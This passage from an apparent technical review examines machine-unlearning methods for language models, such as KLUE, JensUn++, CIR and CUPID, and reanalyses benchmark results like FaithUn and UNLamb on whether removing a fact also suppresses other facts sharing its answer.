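The scores are also less precise than they look. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 216 same-answer questions. If these were independent, the standard error of a score near 65% would be about 3 points, so the 1.7-point gap for NPO could easily be noise. The 20-point gap for Llama under DPO with wrong answers is harder to dismiss as noise. Many of the questions share a small number of answers, so the true uncertainty is larger.

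Plain gradient ascent left the three models at 37%, 39% and 31% accuracy on the same-answer questions, close to the 33% expected from random choice among three options. This looks more like broad damage than suppression of the answers alone. A model that had only learned to avoid "basketball" would always choose tennis or boxing for Kevin Durant and score zero on that question. The test can therefore distinguish the two faults in principle, although an average over many questions can hide a mixture of them.

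For the smaller Gemma, Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the forget set. These are the losses for gradient ascent with a retain loss:

| Share of facts to forget | General test | Same-answer questions | Extra same-answer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.4 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| 5% | 8.4 | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 22.8 | 11.7 | −11.1 |

With six or seven facts to forget, the general score rose slightly while the same-answer score fell by 12 points. A shortcut would produce this pattern, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only 42 same-answer questions, so the drop may amount to just five questions. With ten times as many facts to forget, the pattern reversed. It also reversed at 10% for gradient ascent alone and for DPO with refusals. By then, however, gradient ascent had driven both scores to about the level of random choice, so the comparison mostly reflects their different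 starting points.

A larger forget set does more general damage, which can hide an effect of the shared answers. It also contains more answers, so more of the general test questions share an answer with it. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it shows that the extra loss on same-answer questions isn't a fixed property of a method.

### How KLUE chooses what to change

Yang and colleagues designed KLUE to avoid changing neurons that raise an answer in any context. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer computes for each word of the text. KLUE repeats the following steps during training:

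1. Select the forget-set questions that the model still answers correctly, and leave out the rest.
2. For each selected question, calculate how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the recorded answer.
3. Pair the same answer with random questions, calculate the neuron's average contribution to these mismatched pairs, and subtract a multiple of it.
4. Rank the neurons by the result and keep the top 5% in the feed-forward layers (the MLP layers described earlier).
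5. Apply gradient ascent with a retain loss, but change only the weights that belong to those neurons.

The contribution in step 2 is the neuron's value multiplied by the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that value. A neuron has a separate value $h_i^l$ for each word position $l$, so KLUE takes the largest product:

$$A_i(q,a)=\max_l\left[h_i^l\,\frac{\partial P_\theta(a\mid q)}{\partial h_i^l}\right]$$

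Step 3 then gives the final score:

$$I_i(q,a)=A_i(q,a)-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{q'}\max\big(A_i(q',a),\,0\big)$$

Here $q'$ is one of $N$ random questions, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Yang and colleagues used $N = 5$ and $\alpha = 10$.

Suppose two neurons each contribute 0.50 to "football" when the model is asked what Ana plays. On random questions, such as who somebody's mother is, the first contributes 0.01 on average and the second 0.10. Their final scores are 0.40 and −0.50, so KLUE would probably change only the first.

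The subtraction targets the answer term in the earlier formula, the general tendency to say "football". It should have less effect on the relation term. A neuron that makes every sport more likely after the word "plays" contributes little when the random question is about a person's mother, so it can still rank high. Yang and colleagues tried a variant that kept the original question and paired it with a random answer, which would penalise that neuron more. Accuracy on same-answer questions was 70.4% with this variant, against 74.7% with the standard version, and the score for two-step questions was also lower. They explain that subtracting contributions to the same question removes knowledge of the context instead of the superficial part.

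KLUE had the smallest same-answer loss on all three models. It also had the highest control-adjusted forgetting, if the drop on the forget set is measured with the reworded forget-set questions. Subtraction gives 40 points for the smaller Gemma, 25 for Llama and 46 for the larger Gemma, compared with 35, 15 and 28 for gradient ascent with a retain loss and 3, 9 and 7 for plain gradient ascent. Llama still lost a fifth of the same-answer questions under KLUE, more than twice its loss on the general test.

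The results are weaker evidence for the neuron scores than for the whole package. Yang and colleagues removed one part of KLUE at a time on the smaller Gemma, with these losses:

| Version | General test | Same-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full KLUE | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| No subtraction for mismatched questions | 6.3 | 12.0 |
| No neuron selection | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| No skipping of forgotten facts | 10.1 | 16.7 |
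| Gradient ascent with retain loss (none of these parts) | 8.4 | 13.1 |

Skipping facts that the model already gets wrong mattered most to KLUE's results on same-answer questions. Without this step, KLUE did slightly worse than the ordinary method it was meant to improve, even though it still selected neurons and subtracted the mismatched contributions. Skipping these facts without selecting neurons gained only two points over the ordinary method, so the large improvement came from doing both.

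KLUE may not need to select neurons precisely either. Same-answer accuracy was about 74.5% when it changed 5% or 10% of the neurons and 72.7% when it changed half of them. Changing a random 1% or 5% of the neurons did much worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that excluding irrelevant neurons matters more than finding every relevant one.

Individual examples show what KLUE protected, but also how a wrong standard can make its results look better than they are. When gradient ascent with a retain loss was used to make the smaller Gemma unlearn that Khloé Kardashian was born in Los Angeles, it also lowered the probability of "Los Angeles" for the singer Jamie Grace from 0.56 to 0.26. KLUE left it at 0.57. In another example, the model unlearned Ellen DeGeneres's citizenship and was then tested on her country's currency. KLUE lowered the probability of "United States dollar" from 0.58 to 0.22,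 which Yang and colleagues count as a success. But 0.22 is below an even three-way guess, and the dollar is a likely guess for an American-sounding name, so a model that had never learned her citizenship would probably have given the dollar a higher probability.

Sparing same-answer facts also doesn't mean the target facts are gone. *Erase or Hide?*, which has the same lead author as FaithUn, retested KLUE on these facts with Llama-3.2 3B. The researchers took the questions about the target facts that the unlearned model got wrong, retrained it on a tenth of them and tested it on the rest. It answered 57% correctly, compared with 18% after NPO. Random guessing would score 33%, so KLUE's result suggests that some memory had survived, though only about 20 facts were left to test. With a Qwen model, KLUE's score was exactly 33%. The paper's main results cover the retain set and general ability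 but not same-answer questions, so they can't show whether the methods that resisted retraining better also spared the answers.

### UNLamb and its popular and rare facts

Borisiuk and colleagues took 11,600 facts from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata, and sorted them by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each subject. They used the least viewed 5%, 10% or 15% as the rare forget set and the same share of the most viewed as the popular forget set. At 10%, each forget set had 1,160 facts, and the remaining 80% formed the retain set. In the retain set, they marked every fact that shared an answer with a forget set, about 1,700 for each forget set. They also marked a few hundred that shared a subject.

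The original Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.536 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.051 on the rarest, measured by ROUGE-L recall, a version of the word-overlap measure in TOFU. After five rounds of fine-tuning on the whole set, it scored nearly 1.0 on both groups. Most of the rare facts that were unlearned had therefore been learned only during this fine-tuning, whereas about half of the popular ones were already in the original model.

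Borisiuk and colleagues then applied gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU for two rounds each. The table gives the scores for the 8B model with 10% of facts to forget. The last two columns aren't in the paper but were calculated by subtracting its scores. The first is control-adjusted forgetting. The second is the drop on same-answer questions minus the drop on the whole retain set, which has to stand in for different-answer controls.

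| Facts and method | Forget | Same-answer | Retain | Control-adjusted forgetting | Extra same-answer drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Popular, before** | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.989 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.191 | 0.564 | 0.409 | 0.384 | −0.155 |
| Gradient difference | 0.998 | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| NPO | 0.411 | 0.834 | 0.831 | 0.434 | −0.003 |
| RMU | 0.882 | 0.696 | 0.596 | −0.175 | −0.100 |
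| **Rare, before** | 0.969 | 0.988 | 0.989 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.633 | 0.765 | 0.867 | 0.113 | 0.101 |
| Gradient difference | 0.852 | 0.979 | 0.978 | 0.108 | −0.002 |
| NPO | 0.763 | 0.917 | 0.936 | 0.135 | 0.018 |
| RMU | 0.726 | 0.597 | 0.622 | −0.148 | 0.024 |

Gradient ascent removed more of the popular facts than NPO did, but NPO was more specific. For every point that NPO lowered the score on the forget set, it lowered the score on the same-answer questions by 0.26 points, compared with 0.53 for gradient ascent.

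In tests by Borisiuk and colleagues, RMU hurt performance on the same-answer questions more than on the facts it was supposed to remove. This may be due more to the settings than to the method, because they ran all the methods at the same learning rate. In FaithUn, Yang and colleagues searched for a suitable learning rate, and RMU lowered scores by 36 points on the reworded forget questions and only 12 on the same-answer questions.

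For popular facts, no method lowered the same-answer score noticeably more than the retain score. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU caused broad damage, with no sign that sharing an answer had a separate effect. Some of the wrong replies also look like broad damage. After one run, the model gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette", though a model that had only lost "Paris" should have named another city. After another run, it answered a question about an atomic number with "coffee coffee!!!!".

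Gradient ascent on rare facts is the exception. The same-answer questions fell by 0.223 and the retain set by 0.122, a difference of 0.10. The true difference is probably a little larger, because the same-answer facts make up nearly a fifth of the retain set. Without them, the retain set would have fallen by about 0.10, for a difference of 0.12. The same correction changes the difference for gradient ascent on popular facts from −0.16 to about −0.19, so neither comparison changes direction.

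Broad damage might hide an answer effect in the popular runs, as it may have done with FaithUn's largest forget set. Gradient ascent lowered the retain score by 0.58 for popular facts but only 0.12 for rare ones. Broad damage can't be the full explanation, because NPO lowered the retain score for popular facts by a moderate 0.158 and still caused no extra loss on the same-answer questions.

### Why UNLamb may miss an answer effect

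The same-answer facts in UNLamb aren't matched to the retain set, and they seem easier to guess. An answer shared by several facts is often common, such as a large country, and a damaged model can still guess it. This difference doesn't appear in the 8B model before unlearning, because fine-tuning brought its scores on both groups to 0.989, but it does appear in the smaller models, which learned the facts less thoroughly. After the same fine-tuning, the 3B model scored 0.556 on questions that shared an answer with the popular forget set and 0.341 on the retain set. The 1B model scored 0.348 and 0.129.

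This bias makes a shortcut harder to detect. If the model loses its memory of every fact equally, accuracy will fall less on the same-answer questions because the model can guess more of the lost answers correctly. Suppression of those answers would have to outweigh that advantage before it appeared as an extra drop. The lack of an extra drop for popular facts is therefore weak evidence that the methods did not suppress the answers.

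Unequal starting scores can reverse the conclusion. Gradient ascent on popular facts lowered the 3B model's same-answer score by 0.310 and its retain score by 0.253, which looks like spillover. But relative to their starting values, the same-answer score fell by 56% and the retain score by 74%, which looks like the opposite. Neither calculation is reliable without the probabilities of the answers, which word overlap doesn't provide.

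The same problem affects the results for Gemma 7B. With the rare facts, all four methods lowered its same-answer score by 0.04 to 0.06 more than its retain score, but the same-answer score had started much higher. Gradient ascent lowered the two scores by nearly the same proportion, 22% and 20%. With the popular facts, the methods caused hardly any forgetting, except for RMU, which damaged the other facts about as much as the targets.

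Another weakness is that some methods train on the control questions. The same-answer questions come from the retain set, which gradient difference and RMU both use in their losses. Gradient difference kept the same-answer score at 0.979 while removing some of the rare facts, but this shows only that it preserved examples it was still training on. Gradient ascent and NPO don't use retain data in these experiments, so their same-answer scores are a fairer test.

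The comparison between methods depends heavily on how far each run went, because the same learning rate can be too low for one method to start forgetting and high enough for another to destroy the model. With 15% of the facts to forget, Borisiuk and colleagues doubled the learning rate of gradient ascent from 0.00001 to 0.00002. The score on the rare forget set fell from 0.941 to 0.021, but the retain score also fell, from 0.985 to 0.038.

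Gradient difference left the popular facts intact in the main comparison, but it forgot more of them when Borisiuk and colleagues reduced the weight on its retain loss. At a weight of 0.2, its forget score on the popular facts fell to 0.38 and its retain score was 0.78. NPO scored 0.41 and 0.83, so the two methods retained similar amounts after forgetting similar amounts. At a weight of 0.1, gradient difference scored 0.23 and 0.54, compared with 0.19 and 0.41 for gradient ascent. These extra runs have no same-answer scores, so they can't show whether the methods also preserved the answers equally well.

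Each result also comes from one random seed, which fixes chance choices such as the order of the training examples. The 0.425 drop under gradient ascent is so large that it would probably not vanish in a second run, but we can't tell from one run whether the 0.018 difference for NPO on rare facts is due to chance. The extra drop of 0.10 for gradient ascent on rare facts is between these two in size and would need repeating.

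Results for questions that share a subject are harder still to interpret. For popular facts, scores fell more on these questions than on the same-answer questions under gradient ascent (0.682 against 0.425) and NPO (0.227 against 0.155), which could mean that the damage depended more on the subject's name than on the answer. But UNLamb assigns popularity by subject, so nearly all the facts about one subject should be in the same forget set, and it isn't clear why hundreds of them were outside it. Some may be about different films or people with the same name, in which case the test measures something other than the loss of a subject's remaining facts.

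General ability tests showed little of the damage. Gradient ascent on 10% popular facts cut the retain score from 0.989 to 0.409, but accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.9% on MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, and from 78.8% to 74.9% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense. Borisiuk and colleagues infer that the damage was fairly local to their own questions. This may be because the model had only just learned most of these facts, through fine-tuning in one format, and unlearning in the same format reversed that training. A benchmark of facts the model could already answer before fine-tuning would better show what users would lose.

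### Why the two benchmarks disagree

FaithUn and UNLamb differ in almost every condition that could affect the result. FaithUn's main experiments removed 33 facts that the models already knew and tested them with three-option questions. UNLamb's 10% runs fine-tuned the models first, then removed 1,160 facts and tested them with open questions. The difference in scale may matter, since FaithUn's extra same-answer loss disappeared as the forget set grew.

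The two benchmarks are also biased in opposite directions. FaithUn's same-answer subjects are probably less famous than the people in its general test, which could produce an extra loss on same-answer questions even without a shortcut. UNLamb's same-answer questions are easier to guess than the rest of its retain set, which could hide a loss that a shortcut causes. The benchmarks could therefore give different results even if the methods affected shared answers in the same way.

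FaithUn is still the better evidence about a request like Ana's, because a person who asks for removal wants the model to lose a handful of facts it learned from its main training text. Several of FaithUn's gaps are also too large for sampling error alone to explain, notably those above 12 points in Llama and the larger Gemma. However, it lacks a comparison set of equally obscure people with different answers. If accuracy on those people fell as far as accuracy on the same-answer subjects, the cause would be fame rather than the shared answer.

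### Other evidence from 2026

Newer benchmarks focus more on whether forgotten facts can be recovered than on whether shared answers are preserved. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), for example, extends FaithUn's multi-step questions to more kinds of reasoning and includes attempts to recover forgotten facts.

*GONE* rules out same-answer questions. Its retain questions keep the forgotten fact's subject but must have a different kind of relation and an answer more than three links away from the forgotten answer. For example, a model that has unlearned that Einstein won a Nobel Prize might be asked where he was born. This rule stops a retained fact from revealing the forgotten answer, but it also removes every other Nobel laureate from the test. On these questions, Llama-3-8B scored 0.728 before unlearning and 0.938 after NPO. Unlearning shouldn't add knowledge, so the rise probably reflects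 practice with the question format. Neither score measures whether the model can still name other winners of the prize.

*Calibration vs Decision Making* (2026) looked for shortcuts inside the model by measuring which words in a question influenced the output. Unlearned models relied more on words that merely correlate with the answer. Their confidence still matched their accuracy about as well as before, with an average error of around 0.04, so a developer couldn't detect the change by checking for overconfidence. The measurements don't show that a shared answer caused the change, because the correlated words could just as easily be a name or a stock phrase.

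A more direct sign comes from *Compared to What?* (2026), which tested NPO on GPT-2 and Qwen3 and included control subjects that the researchers hadn't taught to any model. NPO lowered the log-probability of the correct answers for these subjects by 10 to 17, which makes an answer at least 22,000 times less likely. The models had never learned to link these subjects to their answers, so the drop must come from something shared with the forgotten facts or from general damage. The researchers attribute it to general damage. Separating general damage from suppression of particular answers would take two groups of untaught subjects, one with answers from the forget set and one without.

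## Choosing training data and updates that spare the answer

In FaithUn and UNLamb, the damage to other questions with the same answer varied with the method, its settings and the size of the forget set. A developer can therefore partly control the damage by choosing which facts to train on, which parts of the model to change and how unlikely to make the forgotten answer.

### Balancing the forget set

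A forget set full of footballers pushes "football" down for everyone. Adding other sports can cancel part of this push, because gradient ascent on a golfer's fact lowers "golf" and raises "football". In the simplified formula, where all athletes share one adjustable term for each sport, a single step changes the shared term for answer $k$ in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_k(x_i)-n_k$$

Here $p_k(x_i)$ is the probability of answer $k$ on forget question $i$, and $n_k$ is the number of forget facts with that answer. The shared term does not change when the two quantities are equal. The table shows the difference for 30 forget facts from the earlier three-sport example, first while the model still knows every athlete's sport and then once it can only guess.

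| Forget set | "Football", model knows | "Golf", model knows | "Football", model guesses | "Golf", model guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 footballers | −1.0 | +0.2 | −12.0 | +3.0 |
| 10 athletes from each sport | +2.6 | −2.9 | +8.0 | −7.0 |
| 18 footballers, 9 tennis players, 3 golfers | +0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Using equal numbers overcorrects, making "golf" less likely for everyone and "football" more likely. Matching the proportions of the relation prior (60%, 30% and 10% here) works better. The shared terms then move only a little at first and stop moving once the model reaches guessing level.

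However, this balance is unstable under gradient ascent. If "football" drops slightly too low, the sum falls below the count and the next step lowers "football" further. The retain set has to push it back up.

The developer also has limited freedom to balance the forget set, because people's requests determine what goes in it. Adding golfers who didn't ask for removal would delete facts that the model should keep. Adding facts that the model never learned would cause the kind of broad damage that Kim and colleagues measured. The developer can sort many requests into mixed batches or give some facts more weight, but neither helps if Ana's request is the only one.

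Balancing over relations has a weaker effect. A forget fact about somebody's birthplace does nothing to make sports more likely after "plays", so mixing relations only dilutes the push on each one. It does reduce the amount of shared wording, which Yoon and colleagues measured with a simple score:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of single-character changes that turn one sentence into the other, and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. Name questions about other authors scored 0.45 on average against the target questions about authors' names, while other questions about the same authors scored 0.23. A developer could use this score to find clusters of nearly identical forget questions and reword them. Experiments showed the benefit of rewording, but the figures for balancing answers come only from the simplified formula.

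### Adding facts with the same answer to the retain set

Footballers in the retain set can counteract the push on "football", but only weakly under the ordinary retain loss. Suppose gradient ascent has brought Ana's fact down to guessing level. Her fact now pushes the shared term for "football" down with a force of 0.40, while Bruno's undamaged fact pushes it up with only 0.032. If each fact has equal weight, it takes about 12 undamaged footballers to cancel Ana's push.

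Retaining athletes from other sports suppresses "football" further. For a tennis player whose answer is already at 0.90, the ordinary loss still pushes "tennis" up, which lowers "football" by 0.089. Retaining a golfer lowers it by 0.206.

A retain loss that compares the model with its original version avoids this second problem. A tennis player whose predictions have not changed then exerts no push, and a footballer whose probability of "football" has dropped pushes it up by exactly the size of the drop. Twenty footballers would together balance Ana's push of 0.40 once the probability for each had fallen from 0.968 to 0.948.

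Training might strengthen only the link between each of these footballers and "football", while the model keeps getting less likely to give that answer for everyone else. The retain set would then protect little beyond the facts it contains, as in the experiments by Krishnan and colleagues, so a developer who adds footballers has to test the model on others that were never in training. Iofinova and Alistarh trained on facts with the same answer as the forgotten one, but didn't separately score same-answer facts that were left out of training.

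### Controls for question form and shared words

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, 2026) tested how much it helps to vary the training data. They built SUITE, a dataset for removing knowledge of four real topics: the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts to forget. The training questions ask for each fact directly and in reverse, so the model learns to forget both how long after liftoff *Challenger* broke apart and which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The test adds indirect questions that never name the topic.

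The retain questions fall into four groups:

- Topic questions range from other facts about the shuttle *Challenger* to distant subjects, in 16 steps.
- Question-form controls copy the form of a forget question but ask about something unrelated, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- Shared-word controls use a word from the forget set in another context, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific.
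- General questions cover unrelated knowledge.

Half of the question-form and shared-word controls go into training and the other half into the test. Topic questions from the five most distant steps appear only in the test.

For comparison, Peleg and colleagues built a smaller training set in the style of an older benchmark, with only direct forget questions and topic-related retain questions. They used each training set to unlearn the *Challenger* disaster from Llama-3.2-3B and ran the same SUITE test on both resulting models. A fact counts as known if the model reveals it in response to at least one wording.

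| Method | Known forget facts, older data | Known forget facts, SUITE | Average retain score, older data | Average retain score, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1% | 50.5% |

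The better data recovered most of what gradient difference had lost on the retain questions. The improvement in forgetting is less certain, because with 25 facts, a fall from 16% to 4% means going from four facts to one. Peleg and colleagues say that forgetting and retention both improved for every method except RMU, but NPO's retain score fell by a point. They also tuned every method on this topic, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well the methods work.

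After training on the older data, gradient difference showed clear signs of shortcuts. Accuracy fell from 36% to 6% on the question-form controls, which share only their form with the forget set, and from 70% to 42% on the shared-word controls. If each group has 50 questions, as the percentages suggest, the first drop is from 18 correct answers to 3. Other models could no longer find the repeated letter in "Challenger".

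RMU's forgetting seems to have depended on the subject's name. With SUITE's data, the model revealed only 8% of the facts on direct questions but 96% on reverse questions. In runs on the older data, Peleg and colleagues noticed that RMU reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to lower-case "challenger".

SUITE changes several things at once, so we can't credit its gains to the question-form and shared-word controls alone. It also has no group of questions chosen because they share an answer with the unlearned fact. Unlearning the reverse questions makes "Challenger" a less likely answer, so a same-answer control would be "Which shuttle first took Sally Ride into space?" For the fact about 73 seconds, a control with a different relation could be "What is the atomic number of tantalum?", since that answer is also 73. Some shared-word questions may happen to have the same answer, but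 SUITE doesn't score them separately.

### JensUn++

JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues propose alongside SUITE, trains the model to answer forget questions with a refusal, such as "I am unable to verify this information." On retain questions, it keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original ones. It measures the distance from both targets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, and gives half the weight to the first token of each reply, because a wrong first word tends to make the rest of the reply wrong.

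The method differs from its predecessor JensUn in three main ways. It sometimes starts the reply with part of the forgotten answer, so that the model learns to switch to a refusal midway. It pairs forget and retain questions of the same format, which makes the format useless for telling them apart. It also adjusts the strength of the forget loss $L_f$ during training:

$$\lambda_f\,\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon}\,L_f+\lambda_r L_r$$

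The vectors $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the logits, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ are fixed weights. The fraction scales the forget gradient to the size of the retain gradient. Without it, the forget loss dominates early in training, much as Ana's push of 0.40 outweighs Bruno's 0.032. JensUn++ skips the scaling when either loss is close to zero, because training could otherwise fail to start.

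When Llama-3.2-3B unlearned all four topics one after another, 3% of the facts remained with JensUn++ and 14% with JensUn. JensUn produced gibberish in 77% of its replies to forget questions, while JensUn++ never did. The average retain score fell from 53.2% to 51.6%. Scores on the facts closest to the forget set fell more, from 44.0% to 38.7% in Llama and from 38.7% to 29.3% in a Ministral model.

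For Ana, a refusal would miss the never-taught standard, which calls for a guess. Training the model to refuse may well do less harm to other footballers than directly lowering the probability of "football", since most of the training effort goes into making the words of the refusal more likely. Testing the model on footballers left out of training could settle this question, but the SUITE results don't include a comparable group.

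### Editing the layers that look up facts

A developer can limit which weights the training changes instead of changing the data. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier findings that a model recalls an athlete's sport in two stages. Some fairly early MLP layers add information about the sport to the model's representation of the name, and later components turn that information into an answer. The model uses the later components for every athlete, so changing them seems more likely to affect its answers about all athletes.

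Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by training simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's output. Accuracy rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they trained only the MLPs in those layers. They compared this with training the whole model and with methods that select the components that most affect the final output.

In one experiment, they unlearned the sport of every basketball player in their dataset. The table shows accuracy afterwards:

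| Weights trained | Basketball players | Other athletes | Basketball players, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 99.5% | 11.0% |
| All weights | 0% | 98.5% | 19.6% |
| Components selected by attribution patching | 0% | 100% | 76.7% |

Attribution patching estimates each component's effect on the output. Updating the components it selects appeared to work perfectly until the question format changed, which suggests that the update disabled one way of producing the answer and left the fact in place. Updating the lookup layers instead worked much better when the format changed.

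None of these scores can rule out a shortcut, though. The forget set included every basketball player, so nobody was left whose answer should still be "basketball", and a model that had merely stopped choosing that word would have scored perfectly. The score of 11.0% is well below the 25% expected from random choice among four options, which may mean that the model was avoiding "basketball".

An experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closer to a same-answer test. They gave 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes a false sport and checked the remaining athletes. There were only three sports, so nearly every remaining athlete must have shared a sport with someone in the edited group. All the ways of choosing weights did about equally well on this basic check. That is mildly reassuring, but the edited athletes came from all three sports and received new answers, so the edits' effects on any one sport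 could partly cancel out.

On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, editing the lookup layers caused slightly fewer side effects than the alternatives. The score counted how often the new answer appeared for the wrong subject, so it wouldn't have changed if the model had replaced the original answer with some third word. When Guo and colleagues controlled for the number of weights changed, they found no significant difference on these prompts.

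### Removing common directions from the update

Even within one layer, an update can affect many facts. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." Training can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the fact itself, what the model has learned about capitals, or the expectation that a noun follows "is".

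They compared the weight update for unlearning this sentence with the update for unlearning "The capital of Spain is Madrid" in Llama-3.2-1B. The cosine similarity was 84%, which they describe as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly. This figure measures how closely the directions of the two updates match, not how much accuracy the model lost on Madrid. For the same fact about Paris, the similarity was only 54% in German and 4% in Portuguese. The update was therefore more similar to the one for a different fact with the same wording than to those for the same fact in German or Portuguese.

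Madrid and Paris are different answers, so the example concerns a shared relation and wording. A shared answer should add to the overlap. For one word position, the update to a layer is the product of the layer's input $a$ (its activation) and the gradient $g$ at its output, so the overlap between two updates is

$$\langle \Delta W,\Delta W'\rangle=(a\cdot a')\,(g\cdot g')$$

This is the same split as the one for the output layer in the earlier calculation. CIR reduces the overlap by removing whatever is common in $a$ and $g$ before multiplying them. It works as follows:

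1. Run the forget sentences through the model, and collect the activations and gradients at each MLP layer under training.
2. Calculate their mean, and find their principal components, which are the directions in which they vary most.
3. Subtract the part of each activation that lies along the mean or one of the first 24 components. Do the same for the gradients with 36 components.
4. Multiply what is left to get the weight update, and recalculate the components after every pass through the data.

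With $\hat\mu$ as the direction of the mean and $v_i$ as the components, step 3 for an activation is

$$a'=a-(a\cdot\hat\mu)\hat\mu,\qquad a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

Suppose Ana's and Bruno's activations each have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, all of it from one shared direction. Once CIR removes that direction, the update no longer changes this layer's output for Bruno. It still changes the output for Ana, but only a fifth as much as before, so the developer needs larger steps or more of them.

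Removing common directions from the gradients could cause trouble when many forget facts have the same answer. If a layer stores Ana's fact as a link from her name to "football", the update that breaks the link has an input specific to Ana and an output direction that all footballers share. With sixty footballers in the forget set, that output direction is likely to be among the common ones, so CIR might remove the part of the update that would break the links. Removing common directions from the activations alone would protect Bruno without this risk. If Ana's fact is the only one to forget, there are too few sentences to find common directions, and the developer would have to include sentences about other footballers. Sondej and Yang say that any dataset can be used to find these directions, though they got the best results with the forget sentences.

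In a smaller experiment in the same study, Sondej and Yang unlearned the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They used the update for a control fact, "The capital of Italy is Rome", to find the weights whose change was most likely to harm the model's knowledge of other capitals, and left those weights unchanged. When they excluded individual weights, the harm to the Madrid fact was 33% of the effect on a reworded version of the Paris fact. Excluding whole rows and columns of weights reduced it to 5%. A developer unlearning a fact about one footballer could use a fact about a second to choose which weights to exclude and a fact about a third to measure the harm.

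The main tests used dangerous biology and computer security questions with Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning stopped once the model's loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. Sondej and Yang then retrained the model on other facts from the same field. CIR still lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best alternative on biology and 30 times as much on security, although the alternatives were allowed 30 times as much damage. A ratio of 80 means the best alternative lowered accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so the comparison mainly shows that the other methods failed. The WikiText loss is too general to show whether facts with the same answers survived.

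Sondej and Yang's advice on data partly conflicts with that of Yoon and colleagues. They wrote short forget sentences with no unnecessary words, which greatly reduced the damage. They generated 20 versions of each fact but used only three, because using more made unlearning worse. They suspect the later versions were lower quality, so using a few careful rewordings may be consistent with both findings.

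### Separating examples that depend on a shortcut

Kwon and colleagues, who introduced the term shortcut unlearning, tried to identify which forget examples depend on the shortcut. They trained image classifiers on three datasets in which the background usually gives away the class. About 99.5% of the training images were aligned, meaning that they had the usual background, such as a waterbird on water. The other 0.5% were conflicting, such as a waterbird on land. (The published scores for the bird images only add up if the split there was about 95 to 5.)

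They then used gradient ascent to make the classifier forget a whole class. Aligned images, which it had learned first, were the hardest to forget, and its accuracy on conflicting images of that class went up. Kwon and colleagues also trained a second, simple classifier to predict the background from the first one's internal features, and this second classifier did much worse after unlearning. Gradient ascent had evidently removed much of the first classifier's information about backgrounds, which had been misleading it on the conflicting images.

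The size of the rise in accuracy is unclear. On the bird training images, the published scores imply that gradient ascent left accuracy at 36% for aligned images and 7% for conflicting ones. Any rise there must have been small or temporary.

Their remedy, CUPID, begins by measuring how sensitive each forget image's loss is to a small change in the weights. For image $x$ with loss gradient $g$ and a small step $\eta$, this sharpness is

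$$\omega(x)=L\!\left(\theta+\eta\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},x\right)-L(\theta,x)$$

Aligned images tend to have low sharpness because the classifier fits them easily. CUPID treats the sharpest 5% of images as examples of the real class features and the rest as examples of the shortcut. The split is imperfect, but a stricter cutoff gave worse results.

CUPID next identifies the weights that matter most for the sharp images. It scores each weight by half its squared value times the curvature of the loss, a standard estimate of how much removing the weight would raise the loss. High-scoring weights form the causal pathway, which the mask $m$ marks with a one, and the others form the bias pathway.

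Finally, CUPID splits the forget gradient into the part that points along the sharp images' average gradient, $g_{\text{causal}}$, and the remainder, $g_{\text{bias}}$. It sends each part to its own pathway:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big[\omega\,g_{\text{causal}}\odot m+g_{\text{bias}}\odot(1-m)\big]$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. CUPID uses no retain data.

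On test images with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, CUPID lowered accuracy on the forgotten class to 6.0% for birds, 3.8% for human actions and 8.3% for objects. Gradient ascent lowered it to 23.5%, 30.3% and 28.0%. In two of the datasets, CUPID reduced accuracy on the other classes more than gradient ascent did. For actions, accuracy on those classes was 88.2% after CUPID, 90.6% after gradient ascent and 93.8% after retraining.

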